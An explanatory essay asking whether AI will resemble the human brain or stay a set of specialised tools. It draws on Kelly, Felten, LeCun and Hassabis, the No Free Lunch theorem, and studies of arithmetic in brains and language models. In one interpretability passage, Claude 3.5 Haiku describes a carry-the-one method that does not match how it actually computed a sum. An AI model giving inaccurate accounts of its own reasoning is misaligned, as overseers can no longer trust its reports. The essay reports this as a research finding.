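# Will AI come to resemble the human brain in its parts and proportions, or remain a set of specialised tools?

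## What does the question mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems to do work that people do with their minds, such as calculating, remembering, recognising faces or planning. A person does all of this with one organ, the brain, whose parts are somewhat specialised. For a long time engineers built a separate program for each job. More recently they have also trained single systems that attempt many jobs. The open question is whether this work will lead to something that resembles a brain, with the same jobs in the same proportions, or to a growing collection of tools for separate problems.

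The tools are already better than people at what they do. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, and a search engine holds more text than anyone could memorise. *How many faces do people know?* (Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton, 2018) puts the number of faces a person knows at about 5,000 on average, with large differences between individuals. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports tests of face-search programs for the US standards institute, NIST, mainly on 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. By February 2023 the best program in the mugshot category of NIST's test correctly matched 99.88 per cent of 12 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. People do much worse when comparing photographs of strangers. *Diverse types of expertise in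 facial recognition* gives the average person's error rate as 20 to 30 per cent, with similar rates for passport officers.

These figures do not measure quite the same skill. The 5,000 are familiar faces, and Jenkins and colleagues treat perceiving a familiar face as different in kind from perceiving a stranger's. The NIST programs worked mostly from fairly well controlled portraits. Still, nobody thinks a program that matches faces is a mind. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly remarks that people don't call Google superhuman for its memory, because they do many things better than it does.

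### Networks, models and systems

Most AI now runs on neural networks, which consist of simple units in layers. Programmers call the units neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, weights and combines them, and passes on a result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a network for images, in which the first layers may pick out edges and simple shapes and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. To set the parameters, training software feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over billions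 or trillions of examples.

A large language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous and varied body of text. Further training improves its answers, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems. In the standard design, engineers don't assign arithmetic to one part of the network and grammar to another, so any such divisions form during training.

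A specialised system, or tool, does one job or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. A calculator is also a specialised system, although it has no neural network and learned nothing. A general model is a single trained network that people use for many unrelated tasks. It is usually a large language model, often one that also takes images and sound. Some systems are hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. But those tasks all concern molecules, so AlphaFold 3 is specialised if "general" requires unrelated tasks.

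Developers also build composite systems, in which several models and programs each do part of a task. The same report contrasts GPT-5, a single model that processes text, images and audio, with ChatGPT, which combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and other software. Developers may also connect a model to a calculator, in which case a correct sum is little evidence that the model itself can do arithmetic.

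### The parts of the brain

A subfunction is one of the distinct jobs a brain does. *Know Your Brain* (2025), a primer from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), likens the brain to a group of experts who work together but each have special responsibilities. Five parts are enough to follow the comparison with AI. The cortex, the thin, folded outer layer, does most of the brain's information processing, including reasoning and planning. The cerebellum, a wrinkled ball of tissue at the back, coordinates movement. The hippocampus, a small structure deep inside, sends new memories to the cortex for long-term storage and retrieves them later. The basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells affected by Parkinson's disease, start and integrate movements. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and maintains breathing and heartbeat.

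Different parts of the cortex also have different functions. According to NINDS, the parietal lobes support reading and arithmetic, the occipital lobes at the back process images from the eyes, and the undersides of the temporal lobes help form and retrieve memories.

Assigning one job to each part of the brain is a simplification, though. The Allen Institute's *Your brain is amazing and complex* lists spatial navigation as well as memory for the hippocampus, and reward and motivation as well as movement for the basal ganglia. Memory, in turn, depends on the hippocampus, the temporal lobes, and the areas of the cortex where memories are eventually stored. Subfunctions and regions do not match one to one, so someone who expects AI to have the brain's "parts" may mean either its subfunctions or its regions.

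### Coverage, division and proportion

The question of whether AI will come to resemble the brain combines three claims. The first, coverage, is that AI will have every subfunction the brain has. The second, division, is that these subfunctions will sit in distinct parts of the system. The third, proportion, is that their relative strengths or their shares of the resources will match those in a person.

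An AI can have coverage, division or human-like proportions without having the other two. For example, an imaginary person might have only three mental jobs, and be bad at arithmetic, middling at storing new memories and excellent with faces. A single network that does all three jobs, using every neuron for each, but is excellent at arithmetic and bad with faces, has only coverage. A calculator and a mediocre face matcher in one box have division, but they lack coverage because they can't store new memories, and their strengths are in the wrong order. A single network that does only arithmetic and faces, using the same neurons for both, lacks coverage and division. If it is bad at arithmetic and very good with faces, though, it matches the person's proportions on those two jobs.

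Testing coverage requires a list of subfunctions, and published lists differ. *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists brain regions, pairs each with its AI counterpart, and grades the research as well developed, moderately explored or underexplored. Language and hearing get the highest grades, the fine motor skill of the cerebellum gets a middling to low one, and emotion, consciousness and cognitive flexibility get the lowest. The grades describe the state of research in mid-2025 and are little guide to how well any system would do on a test. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) list abilities instead, including perception, reasoning, short-term and long-term memory, creativity and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and feel). An AI could have every ability on that list without a counterpart to the brainstem, because it doesn't need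 to control breathing.

Finding out whether an AI is divided into specialised parts requires looking inside it. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ask whether the brain's division of labour is a general principle of intelligent systems or an accident of biology, and their method is a good example of how to gather evidence on this. For each of 46 tasks, they estimated which artificial neurons mattered most to the right answer, then measured how far the sets for different tasks overlapped. They then overwrote the activity of one set at a time, a procedure known as ablation, to see which tasks suffered. If overwriting the neurons for addition harms subtraction but leaves grammar intact, arithmetic has a part of its own, whereas if every task gets worse together, it does not.

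Some medical cases suggest that a brain can keep its subfunctions without its usual layout. Han and colleagues point out that people who lose a hemisphere to epilepsy surgery early in life can develop close to normal cognition with the other one. Adults may sometimes manage this too. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after a massive stroke left him with the use of only one hemisphere. In that hemisphere, all seven brain networks examined had more connection with other networks than in healthy people. He is a single patient, and neither his case nor the surgical ones show that a brain can do without division, since the surviving hemisphere may itself be thoroughly divided.

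"Proportions" can refer to a system's ability profile, meaning its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task, or to its resource shares, meaning the fraction of neurons, brain tissue, parameters or computation that goes to each subfunction. The two can differ. If a large language model is connected to a calculator, arithmetic may become the combined system's strongest subfunction while using the smallest share of its resources. Anyone who can use a system can test its abilities, but resource shares are harder to measure because the resources must be divided between subfunctions. Where the same parameters serve every subfunction, no fraction of them can be assigned to any one, and a researcher can at most count the computation that each subfunction uses.

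### Four possible outcomes

The outcome closest to the brain is a copy of its plan, in which coverage and division both hold and proportion may. Yamakawa (2021), *The whole brain architecture approach*, describes a method for this that the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Japan has advocated since 2015. Developers build one machine-learning module for each part of the brain and connect the modules as the brain connects its parts. There are far too many ways of combining learning programs to try them all, and the brain is a combination that works. Because few people know both neuroscience and software engineering well, the Initiative first compiles a reference description of which groups of similar neurons send signals to which, with a hypothesis about what each group computes. In the basal ganglia, for example, one group of cells becomes a module that calculates the value of possible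 actions, and a dopamine signal becomes the error signal that corrects it. Yamakawa proposes checking whether the description agrees with neuroscience and whether the software follows the description. The description can include cell counts, so it could record resource shares too. However, the stated aim is abilities similar to or beyond a person's, so the system's ability profile need not match a person's.

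The most extreme form of copying is emulation, a simulation of the brain itself. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain simulation a few decades away. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, models of the worm *C. elegans* already reproduce specific behaviours, while simulations approaching the size of a human brain rely on simplified biophysics.

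A capable general AI would be evidence that AI is coming to resemble the brain if researchers could match its parts to the brain's, and if disabling a part caused the same deficit as damage to its counterpart in people. The evidence would be stronger if nobody had modelled the system on the brain.

If AI remains a toolbox, each job will have its own system, and AI will cover the full range of jobs, if it ever does, by adding one system at a time. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, calls this an "archipelago of experts", islands of competence with no shared principles or representations. In his comparison, a corkscrew opens wine better than a pocketknife does but is useless for nearly everything else. Kilov is answering David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who hold that "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" are not intelligent, however much they can do, because intelligence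 means doing more with less. He replies that human expertise is itself mostly an accumulation of narrow skills, so a machine with millions of specialised modules could qualify as a general intelligence. They disagree largely about what to call a toolbox, and the same observations would be evidence of one on either view. The best performer at each job would remain a separate system, there would be little transfer (improvement on one task from training on another), and AI could not handle a new kind of problem until somebody built a tool for it.

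A composite system that acts as a whole may contain the same tools as a toolbox, but the system, not a person, chooses which ones to use. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call this possibility "patchwork AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any task people routinely do. In their example, one agent (an AI program that acts towards a goal with some independence) produces a financial report by sending a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, and then writes up the results. They propose looking for a network that routinely solves tasks no single member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. In a weaker sense of the term, the members may include people, provided the network sets the objectives and the people do narrow tasks for it. The members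 may also be copies of one general model, in which case the organisation is composite but most of the skill comes from that model.

A single general learner with a non-human ability profile would have coverage, or most of it, without proportion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged". When it was published in February 2026, leading systems scored above 80 per cent on graduate-level science questions, yet simple errors could derail them in projects with many steps, which one would not expect of a person with a science degree. Evidence would favour this outcome if one set of parameters kept doing unrelated jobs, training on some of those jobs improved others, and the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses stayed unlike any person's even as its abilities improved overall. If its weaker abilities improved until its strengths ranked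 in the same order as a person's, that would favour proportion instead. Either result would leave division open, since such a network might or might not develop separate parts.

Uneven ability alone does not show whether a system is a general learner or a composite of tools and agents. Tomašev and colleagues start from the same unevenness when they argue that general ability may first appear in a network of agents. To tell the two apart, a tester has to remove the search engine, the calculator and the other agents, then run the tasks again.

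## Why think of AI as a set of specialised tools?

People who expect AI to remain a set of specialised tools usually think that human intelligence is itself a bundle of particular skills, so engineers have no general ability to copy. They also think that a machine built for one job will beat a machine that has to do everything. Kevin Kelly made both claims in a 2017 essay in The Technium.

### Kelly's essay and Felten's reply

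Kelly borrows the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's phrase "societies of minds" to describe human minds. He treats deduction, induction, spatial logic, emotional intelligence, short-term memory and long-term memory as separate kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. Other animals have different mixtures. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent than people in most other ways. Machines already exceed people on some of these scales. Kelly expects engineers to add kinds of thinking that no animal has, much as they built aircraft with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping ones.

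Kelly also argues from the engineering maxim that nobody can optimise everything at once. A general-purpose mind would do many things passably and none very well, so specialised agents would beat it at each of them. He concludes that AI will consist of many hundreds of new kinds of thinking, none of them general-purpose. He compares them with industrial machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expects engineers to combine several kinds of thinking into larger systems, some of which will solve problems that people can't, but he thinks no single AI will do everything better than we do. He ends by acknowledging that he could be wrong.

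The conclusion that a general machine cannot beat a person does not follow from the maxim, which is only about how general machines compare with specialised ones. Suppose a person scores 40 out of 100 on each of three jobs, a specialised tool for each job scores 90, and a general machine scores 70 on all three. The general machine loses to each tool at that tool's job, as Kelly says it must, but still beats the person at all three.

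*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post responding to Kelly and the writer Erik Hoel, makes this objection and adds reasons to think that human intelligence is well short of any limit. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on little energy, and evolution shaped it more for reproduction and life in groups than for solving technical problems. An engineer can drop those requirements. Hoel pictures mental abilities as sliders, where raising one tends to lower others. The post replies that in most people, strength in one ability goes with strength in others, and that savants, who have one extraordinary skill, are not always worse at other things.

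The comparison with industrial machines also has a weakness. A crane's shape fixes what it can do, whereas one computer can run a chess program and then a translation program. Kelly anticipates this objection and replies that any general-purpose computer can in theory imitate any other, but only with unlimited memory and time, which real machines lack. He is right that imitation takes extra memory and time, but he doesn't estimate how much, and his reply depends on the amount.

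In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten disputes Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Playing centre field in baseball also has many dimensions, including running, throwing, and hitting with accuracy and power, yet every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than Felten because each of them beats him at every component. A machine that beat people on every dimension of intelligence would be smarter than people in the same sense. Felten expects machines to pass us gradually, on more and more dimensions, rather than at a single moment.

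Felten's comparison works only when one side wins on every component, and he says machines were ahead on some and people on others when he wrote. Scott Alexander sets an easier test in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. He says "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is a meaningful claim, although strength has no single essence. Strength is shorthand for many feats that tend to go together, such as lifting free weights and using a weight machine. Whether AI's abilities go together in that way has to be measured. Felten leaves open whether machine intelligence will stay a bundle of separate abilities or merge into one. His reply therefore counters Kelly's reason for thinking that a set of specialised tools could never surpass us, but it doesn't rule out that AI will remain such a set.

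Kelly has since revised his list of parts more than his argument. *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, published on The Technium, charts 49 elements of thought, which Kelly got from ChatGPT and suspects are less distinct than they look. *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026) has only three parts: reasoning from knowledge, a sense of how the physical world behaves, and continuous learning. Kelly wrote in February 2026 that language models already greatly exceeded people in the knowledge mode but lacked a reliable grasp of the physical world and did not learn from their mistakes. He still divides thought into parts, but each part is now very broad. A single language model can supply "a whole country of PhD experts", in Kelly's words, and covers every subject people have written about, so it is much less specialised than a calculator or a crane.

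### The argument from limited resources

A more technical case for specialisation comes from Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One of the colleagues is Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, who long led AI research at Meta. They start, like Kelly, from people. Evolution equipped us for the tasks that mattered to survival, and we call ourselves general because we don't notice the tasks we are bad at. Walking feels easy and chess feels hard, yet computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well. (Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox.)

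Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest player in history, so he represents the best that a human brain can do. Ordinary computers beat him easily, and writing a program that does so is no longer especially hard. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by the standard of other people. The example is good evidence that human skill can stop far below what is possible, but not that people can learn only what evolution prepared them for, since Carlsen learned chess even though his ancestors' survival never depended on it.

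Their next premise is that if a system spreads finite energy over an infinite number of tasks, the share for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. They see the same pattern in ecology, where an organism with traits for many environments never has the ideal combination for any one, and in markets, where customers drop products that are too costly or too inaccurate for the job.

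Nobody needs an AI that does infinitely many tasks, though, and for a finite list a specialist has a sure advantage only if the budgets are equal and the tasks have little in common. With a budget of 100 units of computation, a specialist can use all 100 on one job, while a system that divides them evenly among ten unrelated jobs uses 10 on each, so the specialist should do better. But a developer who can sell ten services may be able to afford 2,000 units, which is 200 for each job. Jobs may also overlap. Suppose it takes 100 units to learn to translate French and 100 to learn Spanish, and 60 of each go on things that both languages require. Two specialists would use 200 units in total, while one system that learns the common part once would use 140.

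AlphaFold made dramatic gains in predicting the shapes into which proteins fold, with a design and training aimed at that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry would match it. The two jobs have little in common, since a laundry robot has to see a crumpled shirt and control its grippers, and hardly any of that helps predict a protein's shape. The jobs could even compete for the same parameters, which would cause negative transfer (training on one task worsens performance on another).

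They allow an exception that matters for the comparison with the brain. A combined system might match the protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each kind of problem to its own part of the network. Some large models already work roughly like this, using only some of their parameters for any given input. So the argument from resources supports specialised parts, but those parts could be separate products or regions of one network.

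Goldfeder and colleagues accept what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that methods that use more computation tend to beat methods that depend on human knowledge of a field. They don't want engineers to go back to writing expert knowledge into programs by hand. They say that as computation grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

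In place of AGI, the paper proposes a goal it calls superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would reach this goal if it could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. Progress would be measured by how fast a system acquires new skills instead of by a checklist of skills it already has, which avoids having to test an endless list of skills. However, learning speed can only be measured on some set of tasks, and a system may learn new board games in an hour but never learn a new language. Someone still has to choose the tasks, and the paper doesn't specify which ones count as useful.

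The proposal also doesn't quite fit the idea of AI as a set of specialised tools. A system that could quickly learn any job people do would be a general learner in the terms used here, even if each trained copy became a specialist. It would be more like a factory for tools than a fixed set of them. This partly resembles Eric Drexler's model of AI services, in which developing new services is itself one of the services.

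### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues rely on a mathematical result called the No Free Lunch theorem. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, had used it in 2017 to argue that general intelligence does not exist. The theorem is about learners, which are programs that take labelled examples and output labels for new cases. A small version is easy to check by hand.

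An unknown rule labels each of three photographs, A, B and C, yes or no. Any rule is allowed, whether it is "shows a face" or one that would look senseless to a person, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labellings. A learner is given the labels of A and B and must predict C's label. A learner called Copy gives C the same label as B, and one called Reverse gives C the opposite of B's label.

| A | B | C | Copy's label for C | Reverse's label for C |
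|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| yes | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) |
| yes | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) |
| no | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| no | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| no | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) |
| no | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) |

Copy and Reverse are each right in four of the eight cases, and no other rule does better. A learner answers yes or no for C given each of the four possible pairs of labels for A and B, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible learners. Each pair of labels fits exactly two of the eight labellings, which differ only at C, so a learner's answer is right in one and wrong in the other. Every learner is therefore right in exactly four cases, and if all eight labellings are equally likely, its expected accuracy on the unseen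 photograph is one half, the same as a coin toss.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a similar example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, given only how it was on the earlier days. There are again eight possible histories, and 128 possible learners. Each learner is right every day in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every day in one. So all the learners have the same spread of results as well as the same average.

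The theorem does not favour specialists, although writers often cite it as if it did. *Statistical Learning Theory (2008)*, an introduction to the field, describes a general-purpose program that does moderately well on every kind of problem, and explains that its average performance over all of them equals every other program's. A specialist does better on some problems and worse on others, and averaged over every conceivable labelling, even a world-class protein-folding program is no better than random guessing. Showing that specialists do better overall requires a further premise about which problems they will meet.

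The theorem leaves out a premise of that kind. It treats all labellings as equally likely, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that this amounts to assuming a random universe, where nobody can learn anything from experience. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning (2011)* gives the example of a sky that people have seen as blue for the last thousand years. Under this assumption, the sky is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

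If some labellings are likelier than others, some learners can do better than others. Suppose each labelling where C matches B is three times as likely as each labelling where it doesn't. Copy is then right 75 per cent of the time and Reverse 25 per cent. If the mismatched labellings were three times as likely instead, these figures would be swapped. David Wolpert, who proved the original theorem, stresses this point in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He doesn't claim that all problems are equally likely, but he denies that someone can justify a favourite program just by pointing out that they aren't, because a program's performance depends on how well it fits the problems that actually come up.

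Even testing programs before choosing one requires an assumption of this sort. In Wolpert's example, one scientist holds back some data, tries several programs on it and picks the one that does best. Another picks the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well. Nobody works like the second scientist, so in practice everyone already assumes that the world has some regularity.

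A weaker claim survives, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald state without assuming equal likelihood. Any program that learns from data alone will do badly in some situation where another program does well, so each needs a built-in bias towards some patterns over others. No machine can learn everything, but one might still learn everything people care about if those tasks have enough structure in common for one bias to suit them all.

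*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real data have structure. It measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A million repetitions of "yes" need only a very short program, whereas a million coin tosses need one about as long as the list of results. Almost all possible data resemble the coin tosses. At most one in 512 random strings of bits has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. But Goldblum and colleagues could compress the labels of most of the real tables they tried, and of standard sets of images, to well below the length that random labels would need.

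They then tested whether one network design suits unrelated kinds of data. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per entry, and fed the images to networks designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels had no relation to each other, so the networks' special features for vision were of no use. The networks still learned to predict the labels, well enough for the researchers to derive mathematical guarantees about performance on new cases from how far they could compress the trained networks. The researchers also found that GPT-3, an early large language model, was far more likely to produce simple sequences than complicated ones. Untrained language models showed the same tendency, so at least part of it comes from the design.

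This directly answers the argument that the theorem rules out general learners, but only to a limited extent. Predicting airline delays better than chance falls far short of matching a specialist. The experiments with tables support using one network design for many kinds of data, but they don't show that one trained network can do many jobs with the same parameters. A system that folds proteins and one that folds laundry could therefore share a design and still be separate tools.

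Goldblum and colleagues also studied what happens when a program picks the best of many learning methods by testing them on held-back data, as Wolpert's first scientist does. Choosing from even a large number of methods did little harm, and the benefit of better choices soon outweighed it. A set of specialised learners with a good way of choosing between them is thus itself a learner that works on many problems, and from the outside it can look much like a general learner.

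In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses coin tosses to examine how much accuracy a general method loses to a specialised one in a world with patterns. The specialised rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73, and no rule can do better for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time. The general rule, named after the mathematician Laplace, starts at one half and learns from each toss. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). After 146 heads in 200 tosses, that is 147/202, or about 0.73, which nearly matches the specialised rule. If the coin instead lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, the general rule's prediction moves towards 0.07, while the specialised rule's stays at 0.73.

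Laplace's rule has limits as well. If the sequence heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, the rule settles on a probability of one third for heads, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts every toss. Yudkowsky ranks the fixed rule, Laplace's rule and the person as increasingly general, because each does well in a wider range of the environments that the real world is likely to produce. Generality requires only a couple of hundred tosses in his example, but the example doesn't show whether it requires similarly little for proteins and laundry.

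### General or universal?

In December 2025, shortly before the paper with Goldfeder, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He had already called human intelligence "quite specialized" and AGI "kind of a misnomer" in a Paris talk, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly responded to the podcast claim, calling LeCun "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers both sides.

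Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies in practice. But he said that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, and some Turing machines can carry out any possible computation if they have enough time and memory. He called systems with this kind of architecture "general" because they could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

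LeCun and Hassabis also read the chess example in opposite ways. LeCun said people are terrible at chess because they can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory. Hassabis found it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. They were answering different questions, since a brain can learn an enormous range of things yet reach only a modest level at many of them.

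Goldfeder and colleagues address the charge in their paper. They use "universal intelligence" to mean acting well in every computable environment, and they take Hassabis's "general intelligence" to mean adapting to any computable task, given enough time and resources. They say people have neither. They don't find it obvious that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but even if it is, it has finite memory, time and attention, so it can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions.

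They are right that a brain can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to label things. Ten yes-or-no features distinguish 1,024 cases, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label those cases, a number with 309 digits. No brain or computer, specialised or not, could come close to representing them all, and almost all of them have no more pattern than a series of coin tosses. Every possible machine scores practically zero on this measure, so it can't help anyone choose between a general model and a set of specialised tools.

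Hassabis's point about Turing machines doesn't help with forecasting either. A laptop with unlimited memory could also carry out any computation, but we can't infer from this that it will learn to fold shirts. The forecast depends on how much time, memory and data the learning takes, which he sets aside by saying "given enough".

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet contains a more practical notion of generality. A person can walk on the Moon and an octopus can't, although humans didn't evolve to do so. Our abilities carried over because the Moon resembles the Earth in deep ways. For example, past experience is a guide to the future in both places. On this view, generality is a matter of degree, and people have a lot of it but aren't completely general. To accept this, LeCun would only have to give up the claim that "general" means "unlimited".

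The meaning of "AGI" has been shifting. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called them AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. By October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, as 程 (2026) reported in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. He regarded high scores on fixed benchmarks as improvements on narrow tasks. He said real AGI would need the full range of the human brain's cognition and the ability to think originally. His proposed test is to give an AI only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it can arrive at Einstein's 1905 papers.

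Hassabis's standard is mainly about coverage, because it requires every kind of thinking that people do. Goldfeder and colleagues address division and proportion. On division, they expect specialised parts. On proportion, they see no reason for the most capable systems to have the same pattern of abilities as a person. Both sides could be right, since one system might do everything a person does, through distinct parts, and play chess far above our level while cooking no better than we do.

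The paper's prediction about future AI concerns how large the specialists' advantage will be and how long it will last. The prediction would be wrong if a single network without separate internal parts matched both the best protein-folding system and the best laundry robot at their own tasks. If specialists stay ahead only by margins too small for anyone to pay for, the prediction will be correct, but developers will have little reason to build specialised tools.

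## How do brains, tools and general models calculate, remember and recognise faces?

The argument from limited resources implies that a specialised tool will beat a general model at a job that has little in common with other jobs. Arithmetic, memory and face recognition can be used to test this, because engineers have built good tools for all three. They can also be used to compare these systems with the brain, because neurologists have described patients who lost one of these abilities but kept most of their other abilities.

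### Calculation

In the brain, arithmetic depends heavily on the parietal lobes, especially the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in each lobe that becomes more active when people compare or combine quantities. Damage there can cause acalculia, the loss of the ability to calculate. In 1991 Lisa Cipolotti, Brian Butterworth and Gianfranco Denes described an Italian woman who had kept the accounts for her family's hotel. After a stroke in the left hemisphere, she could not deal with any number above four, although she could still talk and reason well.

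The reverse also happens. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported on three men with damage to the left hemisphere who had lost their grasp of grammar. They couldn't tell from word order who had done what to whom, but they could still subtract and solve sums with brackets. Neurologists call a pair of opposite cases a double dissociation. It is better evidence than either case alone, because if patients only ever lost arithmetic and kept language, arithmetic might simply be harder and so the first to suffer from any damage.

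Brain damage can also impair some arithmetic skills and spare others. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described two patients in 1997. One, with damage deep in the left hemisphere, had lost her multiplication tables and other things she had learned by rote, but still understood quantities. The other, with damage to a parietal lobe, still knew the tables but struggled to subtract or to say which number lies halfway between two others. So people seem to recall 7 × 8 much as they recall a line of verse, but to need a sense of quantity to work out 41 − 17.

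A calculator uses the same exact procedure for every addition. A computer chip stores numbers in binary, so 36 becomes 100100 and 59 becomes 111011, and it adds the columns from right to left. The circuit for each column takes in the two digits and any carry from the column before. It outputs a 1 if an odd number of those three inputs are 1s, and carries a 1 to the next column if at least two are. In this sum only the leftmost column produces a carry, and the result is 1011111, which is 95. Many pocket calculators store decimal digits instead, but they also add column by column. The chip multiplies by shifting and adding. The answer is right even if nobody has done that sum before, unless the numbers have too many digits to store and the calculator has to round.

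A language model has to learn its own way of adding during training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They first trained a substitute for part of the network, made up of 30 million "features", many of which become active for one recognisable kind of input. Then they tracked which features influenced which.

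Two paths ran side by side. On the first, features for numbers of roughly the right size led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Neither path alone gives the answer, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This works only if the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85 instead.

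The division between a rough size and a memorised table loosely resembles what Dehaene and Cohen saw in their patients. One difference is that an adult who adds 36 and 59 on paper carries the 1, and Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't. Yet when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They attribute this to training, in which the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but learned to do sums separately.

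The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also works outside written sums. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45, and in the references of scientific papers. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and a model can get the year by adding the volume number to the year before the journal started. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. One small part of the network therefore does the same job in many kinds of text, which is a form of functional specialisation that nobody planned. It is unclear how common this is, because the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes.

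Other models also combine rough and exact calculation. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that a model first approximates the sum, then corrects it in later layers by working out the exact remainder when the answer is divided by 2, 5 and 10. Removing these signals confirmed that the model needed them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that handles addition in many forms. It too runs several computations in parallel, each giving an ambiguous result that the others narrow down.

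Multiplication is much harder for these networks than addition, in which each digit of the answer depends on one pair of digits and a carry. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on four pairs of digits, plus a carry that depends on six more pairs. Even models with tens of billions of parameters have failed at four-digit multiplication after being trained on it. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the ordinary way of training transformers (the standard design for language models), which fails to produce the long-range connections the task needs. The researchers also examined a transformer that had learned the task through a method that starts with worked steps and gradually removes them. Its connections formed a tree that picks out the right pairs of digits and stores their products for later. Transformers can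 therefore multiply, but ordinary training rarely teaches them how.

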